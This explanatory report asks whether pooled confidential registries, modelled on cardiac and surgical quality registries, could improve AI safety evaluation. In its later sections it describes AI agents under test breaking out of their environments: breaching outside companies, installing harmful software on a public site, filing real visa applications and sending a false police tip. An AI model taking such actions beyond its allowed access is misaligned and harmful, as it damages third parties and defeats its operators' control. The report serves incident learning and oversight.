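# Can pooled confidential registries improve safety evaluation across AI developers?

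## What is being compared: clinical registries and AI safety records

A pooled confidential registry is a collection of results that competing organisations contribute, share with each other and keep closed to the public. Surgeons and cardiologists in rival hospitals have kept roughly this kind of registry for decades. They submit the outcomes of their operations, compare them with those of other hospitals, and try to improve. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, could also pool their results from safety tests and their records of things that went wrong. It is an open question whether pooling them confidentially would improve the tests.

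The question became practical in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) began breaking out of their test environments. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from a think tank, lists agents that got into other companies' systems and agents that tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. In one case, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the breach fell below the threshold at which state law requires a report. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules do not require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. The public learned of the year's incidents only because companies, victims and outside testers published accounts.

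Proposals followed within weeks. On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that interested countries agree on common categories of incident and securely exchange information, including about close calls, much as aviation does (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan their own standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop with more than 400 participants, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists incident information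 sharing among the areas for future work. Of these, Wong's pilot looks most like a clinical registry because it starts from common categories, though its members would be countries.

### Registries and collaboratives in medicine

A clinical quality registry is a database that holds the same defined facts about every case of a given kind, or about a fixed sample of cases, from many hospitals. *Clinical quality registries*, a page from Western Australia's health department, lists the usual headings as the patient's characteristics, the diagnosis, the treatment and the outcome. For a 67-year-old woman with diabetes who arrives with a heart attack, the record would hold her age and diabetes, the diagnosis, the minutes that passed before a cardiologist opened the blocked artery, the drugs she went home with, and whether she bled or died. By comparing several hundred such records with those of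 other hospitals, a hospital can learn whether its patients wait longer or die more often than similar patients elsewhere. A quality collaborative is a group of hospitals that shares a registry, meets to compare results, and changes practice together.

The reports a hospital gets back from a registry matter as much as the data it submits. The American College of Cardiology's *Risk Adjusted Outcomes in the NCDR* (2011) describes American cardiac registries that send each hospital a quarterly report. The report compares the hospital's results over the previous four quarters with the combined results of all participants, a practice called benchmarking. The measures include how often cardiologists opened the artery within 90 minutes and how many patients died.

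Many databases called registries don't do the job well. *Clinical quality registries have the potential to drive improvements* summarises a 2011 survey of 28 Australian registries by Evans and colleagues. Thirteen enrolled fewer than 80% of eligible patients. Twenty-three did not formally audit whether hospitals had coded their cases reliably, and five did not collect the data needed for even basic risk adjustment, which corrects a hospital's results for how sick its patients were. The missing patients might not matter if they were a random sample, but nobody outside the hospital can tell whether they are.

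In AI, the word "registry" already has another use. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes that national governments keep a central list of frontier models, and that developers enter each qualifying model before releasing it. That list would be for oversight and have one entry per model, whereas a clinical-style registry would have one entry per event or test. Public incident databases are closer to the clinical kind. The best known accept submissions from anybody and publish a filtered selection, but Wei and Heim (2025) point out in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that they lack buy-in from industry and government and often lack the information needed for learning. Most of the top contributors to one of them, the AI Incident Database, come from civil society rather than from the companies that hold the logs.

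### How few developers there are

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades companies on their safety practices, covers nine leading developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and the French company Mistral. Other counts are lower. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a plan for mandatory testing in the United States, refers to roughly five frontier labs. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House in September: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The industry's own safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, also has six members, with Amazon and Microsoft in place of xAI and Nvidia, according to its *Information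 Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta appear on all three lists of names.

Medical registries can have far more members than a registry of AI developers would. *The National Cardiovascular Data Registry*, an older article about one American family of cardiac registries, reports more than 2,400 participating hospitals and more than ten million patient records. One hospital's results are hard to infer from an average across that many, but a developer in a pool of five could remove its own figure from the average and make a fair guess at the rest. Even a handful of developers could fill a very large database, though, if each test run counts as a case, as each patient does in a hospital registry.

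### What the developers could pool

AI safety records include the results of safety evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous or tends to. As an example of a dangerous capability, the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance, in some runs for less than $50. Such a result describes one model on one kind of task, and another developer with a comparable model would want to know it.

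Developers also hold reports of safety incidents, which are events in which an AI system caused harm or broke a safety limit. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026, when a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. In September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour it had observed in its models over the previous six months.

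A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Hoefer's other example from Anthropic fits that description. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and in May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications there. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

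Two developers could honestly record the same event differently if they used different definitions. Wei and Heim sort incidents by their effects into harm events, which did damage in the world, and near misses, which could have. By that test the visa applications look like a near miss. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, sorts events by what the model did. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so compromises the limits its operator had set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A "control near-miss" only comes close to breaching a limit. By these definitions the visa applications look like a full incident, as Hoefer also thinks.

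The last kind of material is detail about how the tests were run, including which tools the model had, how many attempts it got, how hard the testers worked to draw out its best performance, and whether it could reach the open internet. In the visa case, the useful facts for another developer are that the practice form could fail to load and that nothing stopped the model from going to the live site instead. The three agencies recommend confining an agent's network access, where possible, to a strict list of permitted addresses. Another company could quickly check its own set-up against a record that showed whether such a list was in place, but not against one that showed only "20 applications filed".

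### Three meanings of "improve"

People who hope that a registry would improve safety evaluation may be hoping for quite different things.

Developers may want earlier warning of a shared failure. To the extent that they build similar models and test them in similar environments, a fault found at one company may also exist at another, which could look for it sooner if warned. In the Philadelphia case, the model sent its tip in July, Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard in early October. A registry could not have shortened the delay before Anthropic noticed, since a company cannot report what it has not noticed. After that, a registry could have prompted every other member to search its own logs for the same behavior. Repeated entries would also help. Hoefer remarks that one strange event is easy to dismiss as an edge case, while a collection of them begins to show which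 failures recur.

They may want measurements that can be compared across developers. At present outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and publication alone cannot fix this because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential. Confidential pooling might get around the need for publication, but it would not by itself make the figures comparable. OpenAI's six reports are a count without a denominator, which would be the number of runs, cases or hours in which such an event could have happened. A rival that published three reports might have run fewer tests or looked less hard, so the lower count would not show that its models were twice as safe.

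Or they may want evaluators to improve their testing practice. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a case from the autumn in which agents being tested at one evaluation firm targeted the live website of the research group Epoch AI. Epoch responded by proposing minimum standards for evaluators: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards. A detailed account of this one failure was enough to arrive at those standards, without a rate or a league table.

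A registry could succeed at warning of problems, comparing results or improving practice, yet fail at the other two. Warnings can be useful even when the numbers behind them are not comparable, and comparable numbers may come from a test that everyone runs equally badly. Clinical registries exist mainly for comparison, and collaboratives add the effort to change practice. Quarterly reports are slow as warnings, and they would be even less timely for companies whose models change every few months.

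### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum complained in May 2026 that people use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably, and explained how they differ.

The Forum uses "information sharing" to mean the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. This exchange runs in several directions, depends on trust, and is meant to help people learn before something goes wrong. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government authority that a qualifying event has occurred. A law or an order usually requires this one-way notice, which exists so that the authority can oversee the industry. Incident response is the work of containing and recovering from an event while it is still happening. The affected company's own technical, legal and security teams do most of this work.

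A pooled confidential registry is a form of information sharing. To learn from one another, its members would send records to a coordinating centre, a neutral body that holds the data, checks them and reports back. The registry has little to do with emergency response, because a record complete enough to file will usually arrive after the emergency is over. Like incident reporting, though, it has a fixed rule about what goes in. The Forum's members have had an agreement to share safety information since March 2025, and the Forum describes sharing as an exchange of findings, threat intelligence and lessons learned. That description doesn't oblige a company to send every case. A hospital in a registry must send every case that meets the definition, including the successes, because a death rate can't be calculated without them.

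Reporting to government is developing at the same time. The American agencies' voluntary key practices include notifying the government, and in November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in the United Kingdom's approach. According to its slides for the NIST workshop, the Frontier Model Forum has no part in mandatory reporting. It also warns against sharing schemes that trigger a legal duty to report, since companies would respond by sharing less. Wei and Heim give the broader reason for keeping the channels separate. In other industries, few systems aim both at learning and at holding companies to account, because the two aims tend to require opposite designs. Engineers will not volunteer much information to a body that they expect to fine their company.

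Near misses would be useful to both channels, but the Forum thinks voluntary sharing suits them better than formal reporting because broad mandatory triggers could discourage companies from passing on early signs of trouble. GovAI instead recommends expanding mandatory regimes to cover near misses. To encourage early and candid reporting, it also recommends trialling safe harbours, legal rules that shield a company from liability if it meets set conditions. Under GovAI's approach, a confidential registry would receive many events that a regulator already knows about, whereas under the Forum's, the registry might hold the only record of near misses outside the company.

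## How surgical and cardiac collaboratives work

The first regional collaborative in American cardiac surgery began with five hospitals, about as many members as a registry of frontier AI developers could expect. Its founders wanted to prove the Health Care Financing Administration wrong. In 1987 the agency, which ran the public insurance programme Medicare, published death rates for named hospitals. Sipkoff's *Cardiologists Call Collaboration Heart of Effort To Improve Care* reports that the tables ranked 5,500 hospitals and angered many doctors, who complained that the agency had ignored differences between patients. *Lessons learned from the northern New England Cardiovascular Disease Study Group* (Likosky, 2012) reports that every American heart surgeon also received a letter giving his or her own death rate, with a hint that Medicare's payments might depend on lowering it.

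### Five rival hospitals in northern New England

Stephen Plume, who led heart surgery at Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire, asked the epidemiologist Gerald O'Connor to help check the agency's figures. They realised that a single surgeon has too few patients to check anything. *Cutting bypass variation, collaborative saves lives*, an article based on interviews with the founders, reports that a surgeon in the region might lose three or four patients a year in 140 coronary bypass operations, which route blood around a blocked heart artery. If a surgeon averages 3.5 deaths a year over the long run, luck alone will produce one death or none in about one year out of seven, and six or more about as often.

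So Plume and O'Connor invited the other heart surgery programmes in Maine, Vermont and New Hampshire, which Likosky describes as Dartmouth's traditional competitors. At the first meeting the surgeons agreed that the question mattered, that they could answer it better together, and that they would meet again. Over the next few meetings they designed a one-page data form. This took a while because they had to agree on a definition for every item and, as Likosky recalls, had no existing cardiac registry to copy. They wanted the form to record how sick each patient was and to make sure that hospitals submitted every relevant case.

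After two years the group had data on about 3,000 bypass operations. *The 30-Year Influence of a Regional Consortium on Quality Improvement* (Iribarne, Leavitt and colleagues, 2020) reports that risk-adjusted death rates ranged from 2.3% to 5.7% across hospitals and from 2.2% to 9.3% across surgeons. Some of the wider spread among surgeons must be luck, since each surgeon had far fewer patients than a hospital. Differences in how sick the patients were did not explain the gap between hospitals. The surgeons had set out to discredit the federal tables and, in Sipkoff's account, found them more right than wrong.

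In 1990 and 1991 the group responded with a three-part programme for all 23 heart surgeons in the three states, which O'Connor and colleagues described in *A Regional Intervention to Improve the Hospital Mortality* (1996). The surgeons received their results, trained in quality improvement methods, and visited each other's hospitals. *Ischemic heart disease PORT examines in-hospital death rates for CABG patients*, a summary by the federal health research agency AHRQ, reports that each surgeon received results for their own patients, their hospital, and the region. The training came from industry by way of Donald Berwick of the Institute for Healthcare Improvement. O'Connor told Sipkoff that "blame only yields denial", and the training's main idea was to look for causes of bad results in how people organise the work before looking for a bad surgeon.

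Joseph Kasper, an aerospace engineer turned health care consultant, guided the visits. Each visiting team included a surgeon, a nurse and a perfusionist, who runs the heart-lung machine. In the other hospital's operating room, they watched where the nurses stood, where the staff put the drugs and how the anaesthetist worked. Afterwards they told their hosts what they had seen and asked questions. Back home they wrote a report, which Sipkoff distinguishes from a critique.

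Kasper hadn't asked the visitors to find the best hospital, but he came away thinking that the hospitals with the best results were those where people communicated clearly, everyone knew who was responsible for each step, and the team did the operation the same way every time. This is an impression, and visitors who had already seen the death rates may have found what they expected. The visits to Dartmouth are a more convincing example, because they revealed a problem that a table of death rates could not have shown. Teams from the four other hospitals visited, and three of them told their hosts that Dartmouth had no process for care after surgery. The Dartmouth staff thought they had one, but each of them was following a private routine that seemed fine to that person and made no sense to an outsider.

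Visits also produced ideas that the group could then test in the registry. On one visit, a perfusionist noticed that patients' blood counts varied during surgery and wondered whether it mattered. The pooled data showed a direct relationship between red blood cell count and deaths, and the group changed how low it would let the count go. Most surgeons at the time also told patients to stop taking aspirin weeks before an operation, for fear of bleeding. Some hospitals in the group did not, and when members compared the records they found no sign of harm, so they now prescribe aspirin right up to surgery. Neither comparison was a randomised trial, so other differences between the patients could have affected the results. But a hospital that gave all its patients the same instructions about aspirin could not have made that comparison from its own records.

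The group also reviewed 387 deaths among 8,641 bypass operations, which Likosky describes, to find the event that had started each patient's decline. If a patient has a stroke, goes on a ventilator, catches pneumonia and dies, the death certificate may give pneumonia as the cause, but the reviewers would attribute the death to the stroke. Heart failure accounted for 65% of the deaths and, according to O'Connor, for 80% of the variation between surgeons. Most of the patients who died this way had gone into surgery with hearts that pumped normally, which suggested a failure to protect the heart muscle during the operation. The group then wrote a chart of recommended care for patients at each level of risk, trained local teams to follow it, and used the registry to check whether they did. AI incidents would need to be traced in the same way, for instance from the visa applications back to the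 practice form that failed to load.

Deaths after bypass surgery in the region fell by 24% after the 1990–91 programme, though Iribarne and colleagues caution that improvement alongside a collaborative doesn't prove the collaborative caused it. The group still meets three times a year. Its executive committee includes an administrator, a surgeon and a cardiologist from each member hospital, according to Dartmouth Hitchcock Medical Center.

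### Getting the same facts from every hospital

Five hospitals can agree on definitions in a meeting, but the national programmes have to do it through manuals and training. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons, the professional body for American heart and lung surgeons, opened its database in 1990 with 50 participants, six years after it was first proposed (*Evaluating Quality in Adult Cardiac Surgery*, 2021). More than 1,000 institutions now take part, and they do over 97% of the country's cardiac surgery (*The Society of Thoracic Surgeons Adult Cardiac Surgery Database*, 2025). The database holds more than 8.6 million operations (Hui, Iribarne and colleagues, *The Society of Thoracic Surgeons Adult Cardiac Surgery Database*, 2026). The northern New England hospitals also belong to it and treat their own group as a supplement.

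The other large American programme covers surgery in general. The American College of Surgeons launched the National Surgical Quality Improvement Program (NSQIP) in 2004, adapting it from a system that veterans' hospitals had used since the 1990s. More than 700 hospitals have adopted it (Bilimoria, McGee and colleagues, 2023, *Development of the Illinois Surgical Quality Improvement Collaborative (ISQIC)*).

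Common definitions guard against comparing different outcomes under one name. For example, Iribarne and colleagues count "acute kidney injury" when a blood marker triples or crosses a set threshold, or when the patient newly needs dialysis, but they count only new dialysis as "renal failure". Between 2012 and 2017, 1.5% of their bypass patients met the first definition and 0.65% met the second. If two equally good hospitals reported "kidney failure" using different definitions, their rates could therefore differ by more than a factor of two.

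A definition also has to specify when counting stops. The northern New England group's main measure is death in hospital, so it does not count a patient who goes home on day five and dies on day twelve. The typical stay there fell from seven days to five over the group's first three decades, which shortened the period in which a death could count. NSQIP avoids this by following patients for 30 days after surgery, whether they are still in hospital, at home or back in hospital with a complication, but somebody has to find out what happened to those who have left.

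A cardiac registry can include every bypass operation because a hospital does only a few hundred a year. A large hospital may do more than 10,000 operations of all kinds, so NSQIP takes a sample, normally at least 1,680 cases a year from each hospital. NSQIP sets the sampling rule in advance because staff who could choose the cases might leave out the ones that went badly, even unintentionally.

Abstractors fill in the records by reading each patient's chart and translating it into the registry's categories. NSQIP trains them, gives them further training every year and audits their work. This guards against surgeons marking their own results, because whether a wound was "infected" or merely "a bit red" can depend on who is looking. The abstractors are independent of the surgeon but not of the hospital, which employs them. In Illinois they also became project managers for improvement work,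 so the person counting the infections may be running the project to reduce them. Bilimoria and colleagues present this as a strength, since hospitals struggled to find project managers, but it also makes outside checks more important.

### Checking the records

The British national audit of heart surgery automatically applies logical rules to incoming records and sends out lists of missing items. Data specialists then remove duplicates and resolve contradictions such as impossible dates, according to *Effect of on-pump vs. off-pump coronary artery bypass grafting*, a study that used the audit's data. These steps catch clerical errors, but they miss false entries that look plausible and cases that the hospital never sent.

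To find missing cases, a registry needs a second list compiled for another purpose. Every two years, the northern New England group checks its registry against the hospitals' billing records to find missing operations and patients wrongly recorded as alive at discharge. Billing records suit this well because a hospital loses money when it leaves an operation off the bill.

The Society of Thoracic Surgeons' *Adult Cardiac Surgery Database Audit* (2026) shows how much work a full audit takes. The Society picks 10% of its sites each year, 100 of them in 2026, and an outside company compares 20 records from each site with the patients' charts. The auditors check 125 items in most records and 138 in records of operations on the aorta, for a total of 2,565 items per site. They also ask for the operating room's own list of procedures over three months and look for any that are missing from the database.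 At an AI company, the nearest equivalent to that list might be an automatic log of every test run, held by somebody outside the evaluation team.

The pass marks depend on how much damage an error would do. Overall, 90% of a site's entries must match the charts, but the threshold is 98% for complications and deaths and 100% for whether the patient was alive 30 days after surgery. A single mismatch on 30-day survival means another audit within two years. One wrong height barely changes a hospital's results, but if a hospital had 12 deaths and reported 11, its death rate would look 8% lower than it was. Sites get a list of mismatches and have five working days to respond before the result becomes final. The system's weakness is that only 10% of hospitals are audited each year, so the average hospital can expect an audit about once a decade.

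Audits have to check patients' recorded risk factors as well as their outcomes. *Aortic Root Replacement Procedures* compares Danish heart registry data on 847 operations with the medical records. The median predicted risk of death was 6.2% in the registry data and 10.7% after the researchers corrected the entries and filled in missing data where they could. Anyone relying on the original data would have thought these patients much healthier than they were and judged the surgeons too harshly. A hospital could also do the opposite and record every conceivable illness, which would raise its predicted deaths and improve its standing without improving care.

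### Working out how many deaths to expect

Risk adjustment helps avoid blaming a hospital for taking sick patients. It also matters when comparing a hospital with its own past. In northern New England, 24% of bypass patients had diabetes in the years up to 1999, compared with 43% in 2012–2017, so the raw death rates for the two periods are for rather different groups of patients.

The usual method starts with past patients in the registry. Statisticians fit a formula that connects what doctors knew before the operation (age, diabetes, how well the heart pumped, how urgent the surgery was) with whether the patient died. In logistic regression, which the northern New England group uses, the formula is

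ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where p is the patient's probability of dying, each x is a fact about the patient, and each b is a weight estimated from the past cases. The group's founders had to build their own model because they could not find one ready-made, and they programmed it into pocket calculators so that surgeons could also use it when talking to patients.

A hospital's expected number of deaths is the sum of its patients' predicted risks of dying. Suppose a hospital performs 300 operations in a year, on 200 patients with a 1.5% risk of dying, 80 with a 4% risk and 20 with a 14% risk. Those groups contribute 3, 3.2 and 2.8 expected deaths, for a total of 9. If 12 patients died, the hospital's O/E ratio, its observed deaths divided by its expected deaths, is 12 ÷ 9, or 1.33. A ratio above 1 means that more patients died than expected. Another hospital with only 9 deaths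 would have a higher ratio, 1.5, if its patients were healthier and only 6 deaths were expected.

The adjustment can account only for the variables in the model. If one hospital's patients are frailer in some way that the form doesn't record, the model will predict too few deaths there, and the surgeons will look worse than they are. Surgeons who distrust their results tend to raise this objection, and sometimes they are right. The founders of the northern New England group raised it about the federal tables, and changed their minds only after collecting the missing data themselves.

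### Why 12 deaths against 9 proves little

The hospital's ratio of 1.33 means it had a third more deaths than expected. That was only three extra deaths, which could easily be due to chance.

Statisticians usually treat a count like this as a draw from a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events happen. For an observed count of 12, the exact 95% confidence interval for the underlying average runs from about 6.2 to 21.0. Dividing both ends by the 9 expected deaths gives an interval for the O/E ratio of about 0.69 to 2.33. The data are compatible with an underlying death rate anywhere from 31% below expected to more than twice expected, so they don't show that the hospital is worse than average.

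An average hospital with 9 expected deaths will have 12 or more by chance in about one year out of five. In a registry of 1,000 such hospitals, a threshold of 12 deaths would falsely flag roughly 200 every year.

More data narrows the interval, but slowly. If the hospital's results stayed the same for three years, it would have 36 deaths against 27 expected, and the interval would be about 0.93 to 1.85, which still includes 1. A hospital ten times as large, with 120 deaths against 90 expected, would have an interval of about 1.1 to 1.6. Because that interval excludes 1, it would be reasonable to start asking what was wrong.

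Registries deal with this by shrinkage, which means pulling each hospital's ratio towards 1, and pulling harder when the hospital has fewer cases. If the registry pulls the example hospital halfway, its ratio drops from 1.33 to 1.17. More generally,

adjusted ratio = 1 + w × (O/E − 1), with w = E / (E + k)

where E is the number of expected deaths and k reflects how much hospitals really differ. If they are all much alike, k is large, and the registry puts most of any unusual result down to luck. In the example k is 9, the same as E, so w is one half. With the same k, a small hospital with 4 deaths against 3 expected would move from 1.33 to 1.08, while the large one with 120 against 90 would only move to 1.30.

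Without shrinkage, the smallest hospitals would dominate both the top and the bottom of any ranking, because their results fluctuate most. The shrunken figures are closer to the truth on average across all the hospitals, but a small hospital with a real problem will look nearly normal until it has recorded more deaths. Registry staff also have to estimate k from the spread between members, and with five members they have very little data for that estimate.

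The Society of Thoracic Surgeons' star ratings show how few hospitals stand out even with a great deal of data. The Society scores each programme on a combination of measures and gives two stars to those it cannot confidently distinguish from the average. For the period to the end of 2022, according to Baptist Health's *STS Criteria*, 70.2% of programmes got two stars for bypass surgery alone and 96.6% got two stars for aortic valve replacement alone. Hospitals generally do fewer of these valve replacements than bypasses, which may partly explain why fewer programmes stood out.

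### What the hospitals get back, and what they do with it

Feedback shows surgeons how their results compare with those of others, which most don't otherwise know. Three times a year, each northern New England hospital receives a report on the region, each hospital and individual surgeons. The report lists surgeons by code number, so they can find their own results without knowing whose the others are. Members then review the reports together at regional meetings, which makes an awkward report harder to ignore.

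A report can show that too many of a hospital's patients die without showing why. Site visits can help find the cause, and collaboratives have organized them differently. In northern New England, every hospital both sent and hosted visitors. In Michigan, where heart surgeons run a collaborative with the insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield, visitors go to hospitals whose adjusted death rate stays above the state or national average, as Iribarne and colleagues describe. This focuses visits on the hospitals that probably have problems, but the hosts also learn that their colleagues think they have one. Waiting for a persistent pattern reduces false alarms. An average hospital of the size in the example would have 12 or more deaths in each of three consecutive years only about one time in 130.

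Before starting the Illinois collaborative, Bilimoria and colleagues found that many hospitals were stuck at an earlier stage. Surgeons told them that they had very little training in quality improvement and so did not know how to respond to a poor result. Hospitals also lacked the staff to investigate. The collaborative opened in September 2014 with 56 hospitals and a coordinating centre at Northwestern University. Each hospital formed a team of a lead surgeon, an abstractor and a quality manager. The coordinating centre supported the teams with 21 components, grouped under five headings.

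| Heading | Main components |
|---|---|
| Education and training | Twelve online modules on improvement methods, teaching in person twice a year, spreadsheet classes, ready-made material for briefing the hospital's board |
| Comparative reports | A shared data platform, risk-adjusted results twice a year, a survey of safety culture, estimates of the money saved |
| Guided implementation | An experienced surgeon as mentor, a process-improvement coach, a yearly statewide project, two local projects a year |
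| Networking | Two conferences a year, more than 30 webinars in three years, visits by the coordinating centre to 25 hospitals |
| Financial support | Money towards the cost of taking part, bonuses for improvement, pilot grants of $5,000 to $25,000 |

Comparative reports, which most people associate with a registry, are only one of the five headings. Hospitals had found NSQIP's standard reports hard to use, so the coordinating centre designed its own and kept revising them as hospitals commented. The Illinois visits had a different purpose from the earlier ones, in which visitors watched operations. The Illinois visitors interviewed managers, surgeons, nurses and trainees to find out whether the hospital was capable of improving, and they looked for good ideas to pass on.

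The first statewide project targeted blood clots, which can form in a patient's veins after surgery and kill if they reach the lungs. Hospitals already knew to prevent them by getting patients walking early, putting compression sleeves on their legs and giving them a blood-thinning drug. The coordinating centre asked each hospital to record whether patients had received all of these measures, including every dose of the drug. Up to 18% of patients had missed at least some of them. In 30% of these failures nobody had prescribed the drug properly, and in another 30% the patient had refused it. Wrong doses or timing accounted for 8%. Hospitals can address each of these causes, but the remedies differ. The centre then sent out a toolkit with separate materials for doctors, nurses and patients, and each hospital picked what suited its own failures.

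NSQIP records outcomes, such as clots, but not the details of care that this project needed, so the coordinating centre built a second data platform to collect them. It also persuaded NSQIP to lower the yearly minimum for Illinois hospitals from 1,680 cases to 1,300, to give the abstractors time for the extra work. After the first three years, many of the hospitals left NSQIP and kept only the Illinois platform, because they found its data on their care easier to act on. They lost the national comparison of outcomes, but their remaining measures were much less affected by chance. If 18% of a hospital's 300 patients miss a dose in a year, it has 54 failures to learn from, and the 95% interval for its failure rate runs from about 14% to 23%. A hospital with 12 deaths could not tell whether it was better or worse than average.

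## The case for sharing in confidence among developers

A developer that has one serious AI incident a year can't tell a pattern from bad luck, just as a heart surgeon who loses three or four patients a year can't. Supporters of confidential sharing among developers start from this problem. They also argue that the same failure often occurs at several companies, that people report more when they won't be punished for it, and that developers can learn from near misses before anyone gets hurt.

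The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), a call for comments from a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, describes "valuable operational knowledge remaining inside individual companies" as a problem. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) similarly argues that a developer that hears of a new risk or capability at another company can revise its own safety rules and emergency plans. Outsiders' discoveries don't always reach the affected developers either. Longpre and Appel (2025) write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many independent researchers who find a flaw tell nobody, or tell only one developer when the flaw affects several.

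People may write down less if they fear punishment. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" once participants fear a regulatory penalty, a lawsuit or a loss to competitors. An engineer who expects trouble might report only that a test "ended early" and leave out that she forgot to check the network settings, which is the detail another company could use.

A test environment that should be sealed but has a working internet connection shows why near misses are worth recording. The fault and its repair are the same whether the model inside breaks into a hospital's computer systems or never tries the connection, so a company that records the harmless case can make the repair before a harmful one happens. The Forum cautions, however, that reports without context or priorities become "low-value noise" for the people who have to read them.

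Security specialists tend to agree that sharing matters. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks possible projects using input from more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society. Sharing information and incidents came second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a firm that tests AI models and whose tests produced many of the year's incidents.

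### Breaches during tests in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all test how well their models can attack practice targets. In 2026, a model from each company got into real systems that belonged to someone else.

The earliest known case dates from January, when an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside organisations' systems. Nobody noticed at the time. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three more incidents at the company from April onwards. In one, a model obtained login details and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model put harmful software on a public site for about an hour. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and the model got into a security company's systems. In the third, a model broke into a company's application and stopped after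 concluding that the target was real.

According to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026), Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May, reportedly without retrieving any information.

OpenAI made the first disclosure on 21 July, when it announced that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its old test records and halted its cybersecurity tests. By 24 July it had found the three incidents. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not detected anything.

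More cases soon followed. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions in one of the institute's own tests. The model had internet access by design in that test, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains. On 5 August Meta confirmed a breach of another company. Later that month Anthropic found the January case among records that its first search had missed. Google confirmed its May breaches on 18 September, and Sabin (2026) remarked in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had been one of the few AI labs without such a lapse.

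Anthropic's figures support the claim that serious incidents are rare. Its July search of 141,006 test runs found three incidents, or about one in every 47,000 runs. At that rate, a developer that did 10,000 similar runs would have about an 80% chance of seeing none. After the January case came to light, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records from a much wider range of tests and training and found nothing else as severe.

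The small numbers that trouble a surgeon may not be a problem for developers studying minor incidents. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. If most of these are minor, serious ones could still be rare, but a large developer would have plenty of its own near misses to study. It would still want to see its rivals' near misses because they might have different causes.

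The evidence that failures recur is strong, but most of it involves one testing firm, Irregular. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments that Irregular built and left open to the internet through what Anthropic calls a misconfiguration. Meta's and Google's cases also happened in Irregular's tests. Accounts of OpenAI's case differ. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) counts OpenAI among the companies whose models got out during tests with Irregular, while Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes OpenAI's breach to a previously unknown vulnerability that the agent exploited by itself. Several developers therefore shared a failure, largely because they had hired the same firm.

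### What an earlier warning could have prevented

If Anthropic had noticed the January breach within days and warned the other developers and Irregular, they would have had about three months to act before the next known breaches at Anthropic and four before Google's. Irregular adopted a simple remedy after the summer's disclosures, cutting off internet access entirely for the models it tests, according to a person who spoke to Semafor. Doing so in January would probably have prevented Anthropic's three later incidents and Google's three, and Meta's too if that came afterwards. The Hugging Face breach would probably still have happened, because OpenAI's models found their own way out of their test environment.

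But Anthropic did not notice the breach until August, and better monitoring would have prevented its own later incidents without any help from rivals. Anthropic says it did not check every route to the internet before a test, watch the logs during it, or review the records thoroughly enough afterwards.

OpenAI's warning about its case, the first that anyone disclosed, came too late to prevent the breaches at Anthropic and Google, but it helped Anthropic discover its own breaches. Within three days of the announcement, Anthropic found incidents that had gone unnoticed since as early as April, and the victims learned of them the following week. This is good evidence that a warning from one developer can prompt a useful search at another, but weaker evidence for confidentiality, since OpenAI's warning was public.

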